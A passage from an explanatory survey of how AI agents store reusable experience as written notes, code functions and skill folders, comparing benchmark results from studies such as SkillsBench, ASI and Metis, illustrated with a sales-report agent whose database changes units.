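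Other kinds of work are more repetitive. In the tool-maker experiment, GPT-3.5 called a single function for 240 problems of the same type, though Cai and colleagues had sorted the problems by type in advance. When they mixed the types, a GPT-3.5 dispatcher picked the right function about 95% of the time. In Minecraft, many tools require sticks. An online shop's search box stays the same from one purchase to the next, which helps the browser agents of Wang, Gandhi and colleagues. Repetition may also explain why Voyager progresses faster with its library, although its results measure speed and success, not calls to old functions.

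*Alita-G* (2025), a successor to Alita, tried reuse on more varied questions. A general agent works through a set of tasks, and the system extracts tools from its successful runs and replaces their specific details with parameters. For a new question, the harness retrieves tools by their descriptions and examples of use. This agent answered 83.03% of GAIA's public questions at the first attempt, about eight points more than Alita, and used less computation than before. Some of the gain may well come from reuse, but the difference between the two scores does not measure how much because, as *Autogenesis* warns, published GAIA scores come from systems with different models, tools and budgets.

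A larger gain, in robotics, is just as hard to attribute. Li and colleagues report that ASPIRE, an agent that writes and repairs programs for robots, raised its success rate on a set of manipulation tasks from 14% to 62% when it had both a skill library and software that records what happens before and after each command. Much of the gain may come from the recordings rather than the skill library.

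The instructions for writing functions probably matter too. Voyager's prompt specifies generic code. The prompt in *Mem²Evolve* (2026) specifies a tool that solves the current task precisely, and includes a warning against "premature generalization". A narrow function is easier to get right but less likely to fit the next task. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues concluded that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to be useful elsewhere.

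The size of a library is therefore poor evidence of learning. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, under which an agent that writes software has improved itself only if it uses what it stored and does better than before. Reuse within a single long task counts, so the test suits agents such as Live-SWE-agent that write small tools for themselves halfway through a repair. The sales agent can reuse its code more easily because it prepares the same report every Monday. A function for a question that the manager asks only once would probably go unused.

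### The function after the switch to dollars

Suppose again that the database switches from cents to dollars and nobody tells the agent. For a week with sales of $50,000, `weekly_total` now returns 500, which is a hundred times too small. The query and the division still work, so the harness reports no error and the model receives the wrong total.

The function returns only the total, so the model can't detect a suspicious order during the calculation. It can still compare the total with last week's report, but that is unlikely to help if the unit changes midweek.

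The change would have been safer if the company had also renamed the column from `amount` to `amount_usd`, because the query would then have failed. The model would have received an error about a missing column, looked at the database and had a good chance of discovering the new unit.

Testing the function before storing it would not have prevented the error, because the function was correct on the first Monday. When the database changed, the function became wrong, and so did `weekly_report`.

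After the manager complains, the agent can delete the division from `weekly_total`, and `weekly_report` will be right again without being edited. But the agent has to replace the old function. If it saves the corrected version as `weekly_total_2` instead, `weekly_report` will keep calling the original.

The agent could also have written the price-list check into the function, so that `weekly_total` stops with an error unless an order's amount is 100 times the listed price. The model may skip this check if it is only in a note, whereas the computer would run it every Monday as part of the function. To catch a midweek change, the function would have to check an order from each day. The agent would have had to think of all this while writing the function, when every amount in the database was still in cents.

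## Skill folders that combine instructions and scripts

A function such as `weekly_total` leaves much of the job unexplained. The model also needs instructions on which regions the manager wants, how to lay out the report and what to do if a total looks wrong. A skill folder keeps these instructions with the scripts they refer to. Anthropic introduced a format for these folders, called Agent Skills, in 2025. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) describes it as an open specification that a range of agent tools support.

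### The format

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The rest of the file contains instructions in ordinary language, in any layout. The folder may also contain scripts that the agent can run, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

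An agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill in the context, using about 100 tokens per skill. When the model decides that a skill fits the task, it reads all of `SKILL.md`, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when the task requires them. An agent with 50 skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions instead of up to 250,000 tokens of instructions.

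The agent can run a script without reading it. It sends the harness a command, the computer executes the file, and only the output enters the context. If the agent opens the script first, the code takes up space in the context like any other text.

In ReasoningBank and Voyager, the harness found relevant items by comparing embeddings. With skill folders, the model chooses a skill from the descriptions, so a vague description can leave a good skill unused. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Even with a good description, the choice is probabilistic, and *Authoring Agent Skills* points out that no compiler confirms that the agent picked the right skill.

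### The sales report as a folder

The sales agent could store what it knows about the Monday report like this:

```
weekly-sales-report/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/weekly_total.py
  references/sales-database.md
  assets/report-template.md
```

Its `SKILL.md` might contain:

```
---
name: weekly-sales-report
description: Prepares the weekly sales report by region. Use
  when someone asks for weekly totals or the Monday report.
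---
1. Run scripts/weekly_total.py for each region. It prints dollars.
2. Compare each total with last week's. If one has halved or
   doubled, read references/sales-database.md and check some orders.
3. Fill in assets/report-template.md and send it to the manager.
```

| Part | How the agent uses it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Reads it | At the start of every task |
| Instructions in `SKILL.md` | Reads them | After choosing the skill |
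| `weekly_total.py` | Calls it | In step 1, once for each region |
| `sales-database.md` | Reads it | Only if a total looks odd |
| `report-template.md` | Reads it and fills it in | In step 3 |

The instructions are a written procedure, so the model can skip step 2 or misjudge what counts as odd. The script is a code skill, although the harness does not list it as a separate action. The agent runs it through a general command action, as GenericAgent does.

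Combining instructions and scripts helps when the database switches from cents to dollars. The script reports $500 for a region that sold $48,000 the week before, a drop that the model must investigate under step 2. But the folder stores the unit twice, in `sales-database.md` and in the division by 100 in `weekly_total.py`. If the agent corrects only the script, the reference file will still list the amounts as cents. The next time a total looks odd, the model may consult that file and divide a correct figure by 100.

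### Who writes skill folders

Every major agent harness now supports skills, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026). *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and partners' inventories, compared with 37,000 in January 2026. The count excludes duplicates within each source but not between sources, so it may include some skills more than once.

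Most of these skills contain no code that the agent could call. Li and colleagues downloaded 767,430 of the folders and found that 59.9% contained only `SKILL.md`, a written procedure with a standard label.

Agents write skill folders too. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes a life cycle in which skills come from human expertise or from records of an agent's work, then change in response to results. Kang (2026) notes in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* that Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, creates and improves its own skills.

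The Memento-Team's *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes the editing process in detail. Its agent starts with a few basic skills, such as searching the web and using a terminal. For each task, a trained router selects a skill, and the agent can write a new one if none fits. A judge then compares the agent's answer with the correct one. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and edits its instructions or code. If a skill fails too often, the agent restructures it or writes a replacement.

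Each edit can also go through an admission check. The system generates a test case, runs the edited skill on it and restores the old version if the judge rejects the result. Since the test case is synthetic, it may rest on the same wrong assumption as the edit.

The agent scored 13.7 percentage points higher than a static baseline on GAIA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it gained 20.8 points, more than doubling the baseline's score. However, the judge had the correct answers during learning. The sales agent would get comparable feedback only when the manager noticed a mistake.

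### How much curated skills help

SkillsBench tests whether skill folders improve an agent's work. Each of its 87 tasks, in fields such as science, finance and software, has a program that checks the result. The skills come from public collections or contributors' own expertise. They must apply to a class of problems, and reviewers rejected those that gave away the answer to a specific task.

Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

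One task is to identify flood risks from records of river flow. Without a skill, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the method that the US Geological Survey uses, along with the exact function calls, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

Skills raised results by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models have already learned more of the procedures in those two fields. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate. Some led agents to use an unnecessarily heavy method, and others replaced a better approach that the model would have used without them. Long instructions also seemed to help less. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7 points on average, while the half of the tasks with the shortest instructions gained about 20.

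These results are probably optimistic for everyday use, because the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, while published skills averaged 6.2. The experiment tested each folder as a whole, so it cannot separate the value of the scripts from that of the instructions. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that scripts with well-chosen default settings were among the useful features, but they did not rerun those tasks without the scripts.

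Results can also differ between versions of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that its results on the current 87 tasks are not directly comparable with those of earlier studies that used 85 or 86, partly because some of the shared tasks have changed.

### When agents write the skills themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. In one session, they told the agent to read the task and write a skill folder, but not to solve the task directly. The agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with that folder. The figures are pass rates in percent.

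| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills, and bad advice in the skills was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill folder. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task.

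When an agent did use its own skill, an error in the skill could carry over into the answer. One task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The agent had written in its `SKILL.md` that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the script applied a conversion factor of 1,000. In both runs the solver used the script without questioning it and submitted a mass wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill contained a warning against this assumption. However, the task may have been ambiguous, because its checking program later began to accept answers based on millimetres.

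This resembles the sales agent's problem with cents, except that the unit was already wrong when the agent wrote the script. When a false statement in `SKILL.md` matches a conversion in the script, a model that checks one against the other will find no conflict.

The agents in this test wrote their skills before completing the task. The sales agent writes its folder after a Monday's work and a correction from its manager, so it has more information to draw on.

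### Skills distilled from past attempts

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills based on successful and failed attempts at tasks. One agent received cleaned records of the attempts, called workflow memory. Another received a `SKILL.md` that a model had distilled from the same records. A third received neither.

Across 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 59.1% with no stored experience and 55.9% with workflow memory. Skills outperformed workflow memory by 6.06 points (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 11.36). Jiang and colleagues give no interval for the 2.8-point advantage over no stored experience, so the evidence that skills helped at all is weaker.

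The averages combine skills from successful and failed attempts. On one set of command-line tasks, Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without stored experience, 75.5% with skills drawn from five successful attempts, and 51.6% with skills drawn from five failed ones.

Skills also worked better when the model writing them knew which attempts had succeeded. With Gemini CLI on the same tasks, skills written from three successes and two failures led to a success rate of 74.6% when the attempts were labeled as successes or failures and 40.0% when they were not. ReasoningBank, by contrast, tolerated many wrong judgments about which attempts had succeeded. Its notes give general advice from single attempts, whereas a skill that combines five attempts into one procedure may include steps from the failures if they aren't labeled.

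Jiang and colleagues had a model classify how the skills affected each run. In 65.7% of cases, the skill gave the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a plan for checking the result. It supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without stored experience to 0.2% with skills. Wrong algorithms fell only slightly, from 8.3% to 7.4%.

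Agents that used workflow memory ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% for agents with skills, probably because the workflow records retained dead ends and irrelevant detail. But agents with skills misapplied or ignored them in 10.0% of cases. Some followed the instructions mechanically or failed to notice that a condition no longer held.

Agents also choose the wrong folders more often when they have more to choose from. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, including the right ones for the task. The share of skills used that were the right ones fell from 29.6% with 5 skills to 3.3% with 100, but task success barely changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents often opened several folders, and a related skill could still contain something useful.

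### Turning instructions into programs

If a written procedure works, an agent could convert more of it into code. *AIP* (Blumenfeld and Webber, 2026) presents a way to do this for existing skill folders, using a format that represents a skill as a graph of steps. Blumenfeld and Webber work for Neo4j, which makes graph databases.

A model divides a written skill into a graph of steps with declared inputs and outputs, and software checks that the graph has the required structure. Steps that follow fixed rules have scripts, while those that need judgment are described in ordinary language. In a skill that searches telescope data for planets, the model chooses a search method using a reference document, and scripts then run the search and test the candidate planet.

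Blumenfeld and Webber had Claude Opus 4.7 convert the curated skills for 27 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each task five times with each version. The pass rate was 53.3% with the original skills and 67.4% with the converted ones. The average score, which includes partial credit, was higher for the converted skills on 12 tasks, lower on two and equal on 13.

Some of the largest gains came on tasks where the original skill was mostly prose and the agent had to work out the code again each time. In a task about grouping observations of clouds on Mars, Sonnet passed two of five attempts with 309 lines of written guidance and all five with the converted skill.

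Despite the conversion, the model reads the graph as text. The agent can still skip a step, because Blumenfeld and Webber leave it to future work to build software that enforces the order. Only the scripts are executable, so the gain may come from having a stronger model write code in advance. A plain skill folder with the same scripts might do equally well, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

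Conversion can also make an occasional mistake happen on every run. The script in an early version of a skill for writing job offers looked for a field called `RELOCATION` when the template used `RELOCATION_PACKAGE`, and all five attempts failed. After an agent traced the error to the script, Blumenfeld and Webber changed the instructions for conversion and converted the skill again, and all five attempts succeeded.

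The check on inputs and outputs would not help with the sales database, because amounts in cents and amounts in dollars are both numbers. The agent would also have to declare the unit and compare it with the data.

The method also depends on having a good skill to convert. In an early trial, skills that the model wrote from the task description alone passed none of 15 attempts, while curated skills passed 11. The model-written scripts used the wrong methods, including a parser that rejected valid input.

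*Muscle Memory for Agents* uses "compile" in a rather different sense. Ghiasnezhad Omran, Lanka and colleagues (2026) of Google Cloud argue that assistants should turn users' recurring requests into specialist agents instead of retrieving notes about them. Their system searches past conversations for patterns and writes a Python module for each recurring kind of task. Each module contains the user's preferences and calls a language model itself when a new request matches.

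The module is a program, but its answer still depends on how well a model follows instructions. Unlike `weekly_total`, a specialist that writes the sales report could follow its instructions well one week and badly the next.

To test the system, Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues had models play five users, including a café owner and a software engineer. A specialist responded to 36 of 50 requests that resembled earlier ones, and a judge model preferred its response to an ordinary assistant's in 32 of those cases. On a four-point scale, the personalization score rose from 1.67 to 3.72, while accuracy fell from 3.92 to 3.64. In one case, a statistics specialist wrote code that crashed because of a wrong argument name.

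The ordinary assistant had no memory of the user, so the test does not support the claim that specialists are better than retrieved notes. A fair comparison would give the assistant notes on the same preferences.

### One format for memory and skills

Kang does the reverse and stores an agent's notes in a skill folder. The skill's description contains the most important reminders, `SKILL.md` indexes the rest, and the reference files contain the details. The agent can then find a past lesson the same way it finds a procedure, without a separate system for retrieving notes.

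The evidence that this works is slight. Kang studied one deployed system and a task that the agent had failed in all six attempts without the relevant lesson. With one version of the lesson, it failed in none of eight attempts, and with another version, it failed in one of eight. But Kang had picked the task because of the earlier failures, and the attempts without the lesson were made at a different time. In another small test, the agent succeeded in eight of ten attempts both when the lesson was in the skill's description and when it came from a keyword search.

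Kang's more useful point is that an agent can read all its memory in the same way but should write to it in two ways, adding to its history and replacing its current procedures. The history has to preserve what happened, including advice that later proved wrong, while a procedure should reflect what the agent now believes and be checked again after each change. In the system Kang studied, only one of the four ways to change the memory recorded both the expected effect of a change and its actual outcome.

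The sales agent should record the manager's two complaints in the history, each with its date. After the switch to dollars, the agent would replace "amounts are in cents" in `sales-database.md`, remove the division from `weekly_total.py` and test the script on a recent week. There would then be no old note to contradict the new one, and the reason the earlier script divided by 100 would still be in the history.

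## Experiments comparing text and code as memory

The sales agent could keep its written procedure for the Monday report, replace it with `weekly_report`, or store both. An experiment comparing these options should give the same model the same past tasks and vary only whether it stores text, code, or both. SkillsBench tests instructions and scripts together, so it doesn't make this comparison.

Four studies compare code skills and notes more directly, and their results conflict. In 2025, code skills beat notes on a large set of web tasks. In two 2026 studies, which used simulated apps, office software and data analysis, notes usually did better than code skills.

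### When the model reads both forms

Mind2Web is a set of web tasks, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step the model picks a page element and an action, and a program compares its choice with the correct one. *Agent Workflow Memory* used these tasks to test whether the format of a stored routine matters. GPT-4 received routines that a model had extracted from training examples. In one version, each step ended with an action in code, such as `CLICK({submit-id})`. In another, GPT-3.5 had reworded the actions in ordinary language, such as "CLICK the submit button". A third version kept the code and also let the agent call each routine as a function. The baseline is MindAct, an earlier method without stored routines. The figures are percentages.

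| Memory | Correct element | Correct step | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MindAct) | 41.6 | 36.2 | 2.0 |
| Actions in code, read | 50.6 | 45.1 | 4.8 |
| Actions in words, read | 51.2 | 45.4 | 3.6 |
| Actions in code, read and callable | 51.8 | 46.4 | 3.6 |

Routines helped, but it made little difference whether the model received them as code or as text. The two versions were also very similar, because GPT-3.5 reworded only the action in each step and left the description of the page and the reasoning behind the action unchanged.

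Making the routines callable raised the share of correct steps by 1.3 points. The paper's text describes the share of tasks completed correctly as unchanged, but its table shows a fall from 4.8% to 3.6%. The agent called a routine in only 18.5% of tasks, so this was a weak test of callable code. The benchmark also fixes the number of steps, so a routine can't score higher by taking fewer.

Some routines were poorly suited to being functions. When a user types "New York" into a flight search, the website may list nearby airports. A function that fills in the whole form can't take this list into account, whereas a model following a written routine can look at the page and choose an airport.

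### Testing each function before storing it

Wang and colleagues developed Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a method in which a browser agent adds functions to its action set only after testing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet operates the browser, judges the attempts and writes the functions.

After each task, the model judges from the record whether the attempt succeeded. If so, the model writes one or more short Python functions. In one example, the agent opens a shop's list of reviews, searches it for the word "satisfied" and sends the user the answer "2". The model turns the clicks into `open_marketing_reviews()` and `search_reviews(...)`. The test then has four steps:

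1. The model rewrites the record of the attempt so that calls to the new functions replace the clicks they cover.
2. The harness deletes any ordinary actions after the last function call. In the example, this removes the message with the answer "2". If the message stayed in, the run would end with the right answer even if the functions did nothing.
3. The harness carries out the shortened record on the website, and the agent completes the task from there.
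4. The functions called in this run enter the library if the model judges the task solved, the run used at least one new function, and every such call changed the page.

Voyager also stored a function only after its critic approved it, but the critic judged the run for which GPT-4 had written the function. ASI instead tests the finished function by repeating the task with it. New functions passed this test 15.6% of the time. The text-based agent that Wang and colleagues used for comparison had no such test and added routines 31.4% of the time.

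To pass the test, a function has to work only on the task it came from, and the model that judges it can be wrong.

### What produced the gain on WebArena

Wang and colleagues ran ASI on the 812 tasks of WebArena and compared it with a text-based agent. The text-based agent used the method of *Agent Workflow Memory* with the same model and cleaned records.

| Memory | Success (%) | Steps per task |
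|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| Text | 36.3 | 5.9 |
| Code skills | 40.4 | 5.0 |

The paper's headline improvements for code skills, 23.5% over no memory and 11.3% over text, are relative. The absolute gains are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. Code skills beat text on all five websites, but on tasks that involve several websites they only matched the no-memory agent's 20.8%.

Unlike the text-based agent, the agent with code skills could call its routines and had tested them. Wang and colleagues ran further versions on the shopping website to separate the effects of these two differences.

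| What the agent stored | How it used the routines | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Read them | 32.6 |
| Tested programs | Read them | 36.4 |
| Tested programs rewritten as text | Read them | 39.0 |
| Tested programs | Called them | 40.1 |

Callable code scored 7.5 points higher than untested text. Text based on tested programs scored only 1.1 points lower than callable code, so about 85% of the gain came without the agent calling anything. The agent did worse when it was given the programs to read than when it was given the same routines in words, probably because it often tried to call the programs.

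Tested programs did better than untested text, and Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the testing. But the model also had to write its routines differently. The untested text contained redundant steps and details of particular tasks. One routine was for finding gaming accessories, although most of its steps would suit any product, and another combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list. The prompt for programs specifies short functions with arguments, which may lead to cleaner routines even without testing. The comparison did not include untested programs, which would have shown how much the testing contributed.

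The paper's text gives the first improvement as 4.2 points, but the table implies 3.8. In the main results, the text-based agent scored 34.8% on the shopping website, not 32.6%, which is the score of the agent without memory. If 34.8% is the right starting point, the total gain is 5.3 points, and callable code still accounts for 1.1 of them. Either way, most of the gain does not come from calling the functions, but the benefit of tested text could be 4.2 points or 6.4.

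### Longer tasks and unfamiliar websites

Calling a function may matter more when a task repeats the same operations. Wang and colleagues wrote longer tasks, such as putting five products in a shopping cart, and measured the share of checkpoints the agent reached. Across five websites, the share averaged 41.3% without memory, 59.5% with text and 80.2% with code skills. The difference between text and code was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

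In one of these tasks, a user who has moved wants to change both a billing and a shipping address. The agent without memory reached its limit of 50 steps before it finished. The agent with text memory succeeded in 27 steps, and the agent with functions for opening the address settings and filling in the form needed four. Wang and colleagues wrote these tasks to show the strengths of functions, so the results are weaker evidence of how often ordinary users would see such reductions.

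They also moved the agent from WebArena's simulated websites to Target, Reddit and Google Maps, with ten questions for each. These are its success rates, in percent, before it had learned anything on the new sites.

| Memory | Target | Reddit | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| Text | 80.0 | 56.7 | 100.0 |
| Code skills | 90.0 | 76.7 | 93.3 |

The agent took significantly fewer steps with code than with text, but the difference in success was not significant (p = 0.17). A function for searching for products also worked on Target, but one for sorting them failed because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually recognized the mismatch and didn't call the function.

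### Memory from earlier tasks only

*Metis* (2026), from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Wuhan University, found that an agent can do worse with code skills than with no memory. The researchers had GPT-4o attempt 90 training tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps also used to test ACE. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, read the record of each task and wrote either advice for GPT-4o to read or functions for it to call. GPT-4o saw a function's name, inputs and description, but not its code.

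In one version of the experiment, Claude wrote the memory from all 90 tasks, and GPT-4o then attempted the same tasks again. In the other, GPT-4o worked through the tasks in order and could use only what Claude had written about earlier ones. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Memory | Written from all 90 tasks | Written from earlier tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Text | 78.9 | 73.3 |
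| Code skills | 75.6 | 53.3 |

When memory could come only from earlier tasks, the score fell by 5.6 points with text and by 22.3 points with code. The agent with code skills solved 48 tasks, nine fewer than the agent with no memory.

Part of the 22.3 points does not come from transfer. Before the rerun with memory from all 90 tasks, the researchers removed one broken function by hand but did not correct the text. An agent that starts with an empty memory also gets little help on its first few tasks. That could bring its score closer to 63.3% but not below it, so the functions did harm unless the agent lost the nine tasks by chance.

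*Metis* attributes the harm to the way Claude wrote the functions. Each one came from a single attempt, and some attempts had taken a wrong approach. GPT-4o could adapt or ignore poor advice, but a faulty function behaved the same way every time. The agent also tended to accept a wrong or empty result from a function, whereas with text it more often checked the app again and recovered.

On the tasks that GPT-4o solved under all three conditions, it needed the fewest tokens and steps with code. It used 2.4 million tokens and 375 steps without memory, 1.5 million tokens and 272 steps with text, and 1.1 million tokens and 204 steps with code.

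### Writing code only after repeated use

*Metis* proposes a memory system that starts with text and later converts some of it to code. Its notes cover facts about the environment, common mistakes and plans for recurring procedures, and only the plans can become code.

For each plan *p*, the system keeps a list *B*(*p*) of the tasks for which the harness has selected the plan. It has a model write code when the list reaches a set length θ:

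|*B*(*p*)| ≥ θ

The list can include failed tasks, because it shows only that similar requests keep coming up. The model receives the plan, the users' requests and descriptions of existing functions, and it can test code in a copy of the environment. It doesn't receive the records of the attempts, which contain mistakes and details of particular tasks. It is told to write small functions that each serve at least two requests with different structures, and to make whatever varies between requests an argument.

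A new function enters the library if it compiles together with any other functions it needs. If it doesn't compile, the model has one chance to fix it. This admission check is weaker than ASI's because it doesn't require the function to solve a task.

With θ set to three, the sales agent would follow its written procedure for three more Mondays and then consider writing code. But the Monday reports might not be enough, because they all have the same structure. If the manager also asked for a comparison of two months, `weekly_total` would serve both kinds of request and could qualify.

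The researchers tested parts of the system separately. Each version built its memory on AppWorld's training tasks and then attempted a small set of other tasks without further learning.

| Version | Success (%) | Tokens to build memory (millions) | Tokens per task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 56.1 | 0 | 74.4 |
| Text only | 62.3 | 4.96 | 55.6 |
| Code only | 60.2 | 4.89 | 58.7 |
| Both, with code after every task | 63.2 | 11.6 | 49.9 |
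| Both, with code after repeated use | 66.7 | 7.9 | 54.5 |

Combining text with selective code worked best, scoring 4.4 points above text alone. Writing code after every task cost more and lowered success by 3.5 points. The agent ever used only 41% of the functions written that way, compared with 56% when the system waited for repeated use before writing code.

The version with only code has no plans, so it can't count how often the agent uses one and instead writes functions after every task. It did the same in the experiment with 90 tasks, but this time it did better than no memory. *Metis* credits the compilation check and keeping records of attempts away from the model that writes the code. The test also differed in that the agent had a complete library from the first task.

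The two experiments also differ in how many more tokens it took to write code than text. In the experiment with 90 tasks, writing text took 3.3 million tokens and writing code took 4.3 million. Claude could usually write advice after reading the record once. To write a function, it also had to look up how the apps worked, run a draft and fix errors, so it made 562 calls compared with 224 for text. In the later experiment, code still took more rounds per task than text (6.08 compared with 2.84), but the model that wrote the code no longer read the long records, and the token totals were almost the same.

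### How many tasks repay the cost of code

The selective version uses more tokens than text alone to build its memory and slightly fewer on each task. If *n* is the number of tasks after which the savings cover the extra cost, then

*n* = (7,900,000 − 4,960,000) / (55,600 − 54,500) = 2,940,000 / 1,100 ≈ 2,700

An agent that completes 100 similar tasks a day would reach this point in about 27 days. The estimate is rough because the saving of 1,100 tokens is a small difference between two rounded averages. Rounding alone could put the answer between about 2,400 and 3,000 tasks. Also, Claude Sonnet 4.6 builds the memory and GPT-4o does the tasks, so equal numbers of tokens may not cost the same.

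Text saves as many tokens as it took to build much sooner than code does. Building it takes 4.96 million tokens, and it saves 18,800 tokens per task compared with no memory, so it breaks even after about 260 tasks. Once an agent has good notes, adding code saves few additional tokens on an average task.

In this experiment, accuracy is a stronger reason to add code than token savings. If the 4.4-point advantage held over 2,700 tasks, the agent would complete about 120 more tasks than with text alone. Someone who values each success highly might find code worth adding long before it saves any tokens.

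Writing code after every task would make up for the extra tokens it uses over text sooner, after about 1,200 tasks, because it saves 5,700 tokens on each one. But the agent would lose most of the gain in accuracy. A system that minimized tokens could therefore end up with a larger and less useful library.

### Whole tasks and parts of tasks

A function for an entire task is harder to reuse than a function for one part of it. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) varied the scope and format of stored items. They tested 11 models, from small open models to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 417 AppWorld tasks, 300 OfficeBench tasks with office documents and email, and 92 KramaBench data-analysis tasks.

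One agent attempted each whole task and then wrote a single note or function for it. Another divided the task into subtasks and wrote a note or function after each. One task was to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart. The function for the whole task kept the product's name as a default value. The functions for the subtasks logged in, filtered the cart and placed an order, so they were easier to reuse in later shopping tasks.

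The harness retrieved up to five items at a time by comparing their descriptions with the current task or subtask. A code skill appeared in the context in full, and the agent could also call it. The averages below are percentages across all models and benchmarks.

| Scope | No memory | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtask | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Text beat code by 2.9 points for whole tasks and 1.4 points for subtasks. Scope mattered at least as much as format, since both forms lowered success when they covered whole tasks and raised it when they covered subtasks. This difference seems to come from the items themselves as well as the agents that used them. When Feng and colleagues gave two models working on whole tasks the subtask agent's library, success was 9.9 points higher on average than with the models' own library.

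A few models account for much of the difference between text and code. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 27.3% of AppWorld tasks without memory but only 1.0% when its memory held functions for whole tasks. With these functions, it stopped within two steps in 69% of the tasks because it called one retrieved function and then treated the task as complete. Without this model, the average gap for whole tasks would shrink from 2.9 points to about 1.7. For subtasks, another open model, Nemotron-Super-120B, accounts for more than half of the 1.4-point gap.

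The pattern held when Feng and colleagues reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order. Compared with no memory, subtask notes raised success by 3.8 points in the original run and 3.6 in the new one, while subtask functions raised it by 2.0 and 2.5 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, as it benefited from code when the functions were small. On AppWorld, when it worked in subtasks, it solved 68.3% of tasks without memory, 72.4% with text and 77.5% with code. Code also beat text on OfficeBench, by 48.7% to 46.0%, but was slightly behind on KramaBench. When each function covered a whole task, the model solved only 52.3% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 68.1% without memory.

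Feng and colleagues also looked for a property of stored items that would explain the results. They compare embeddings to find the similarity *c*ⱼ between an item *s* and each of the *N* tasks in a benchmark, and combine two measures:

specificity(*s*) = Pr[maxⱼ *c*ⱼ ≥ similarity of two random tasks]

abstractness(*s*) = exp(*H*) / *N*

utility(*s*) = specificity(*s*) × abstractness(*s*)

An item has high specificity if it closely matches at least one task. To measure abstractness, they convert the similarities into weights that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy *H*, which is larger when the weights are more even. An item equally similar to every task has an abstractness of 1, while an item with all its weight on one task scores 1/*N*. A useful item should match real tasks without being tied to just one of them.

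Text scored higher than code on utility for every benchmark and both scopes. Agents also succeeded more often with high-scoring items. On AppWorld, two models solved 15.4% of the tasks when they used only the higher-scoring half of a whole-task library, compared with 10.2% when they used the other half. The difference was much smaller with the subtask library (30.5% and 29.6%).

The score measures how widely an item seems to apply, not whether it is correct. A function that divides dollars by 100 would score the same as one that doesn't, if their descriptions matched. So the result helps explain why some functions rarely fit a new task, but not why a function can fail on a task it does fit.

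### Why the results differ

The studies mean different things by code and check it in different ways before storing it.

| Study | What the agent does with code | Check before storage | Better form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Workflow Memory*, main comparison | Reads it | None by running it | Little difference |
| Wang and colleagues | Calls it | It must work on the original task | Code |
| *Metis*, 90 tasks in order | Calls it without seeing the code | The model debugs its own function | Text |
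| *Metis*, separate parts | Calls it without seeing the code | It must compile | Text slightly, but both together are best |
| Feng and colleagues | Reads it and can call it | It must load | Text on average |

Testing is probably the most important difference. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, attributes ASI's advantage over text partly to running programs before storing them. Across the systems it covers, libraries with some real check usually did better than those that accepted whatever the agent proposed, though stricter checks were not always better. Feng and colleagues removed functions only if they failed to load, and between 75% and 83% of their stored items, depending on the condition, came from tasks the agent had not solved. A function based on a failed attempt may repeat the failure, whereas a note about it can still contain sound advice.

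An agent can also benefit from writing its knowledge as code even if it never uses that code to act. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. An earlier version kept its memory in prose, while the newer one keeps most of it in scripts that reconstruct or simulate the game. The agent can detect a wrong rule by running a script on the recorded moves and checking whether the output matches what happened. This was a redesign, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the result from the shopping website, where text based on tested programs did almost as well as the programs.

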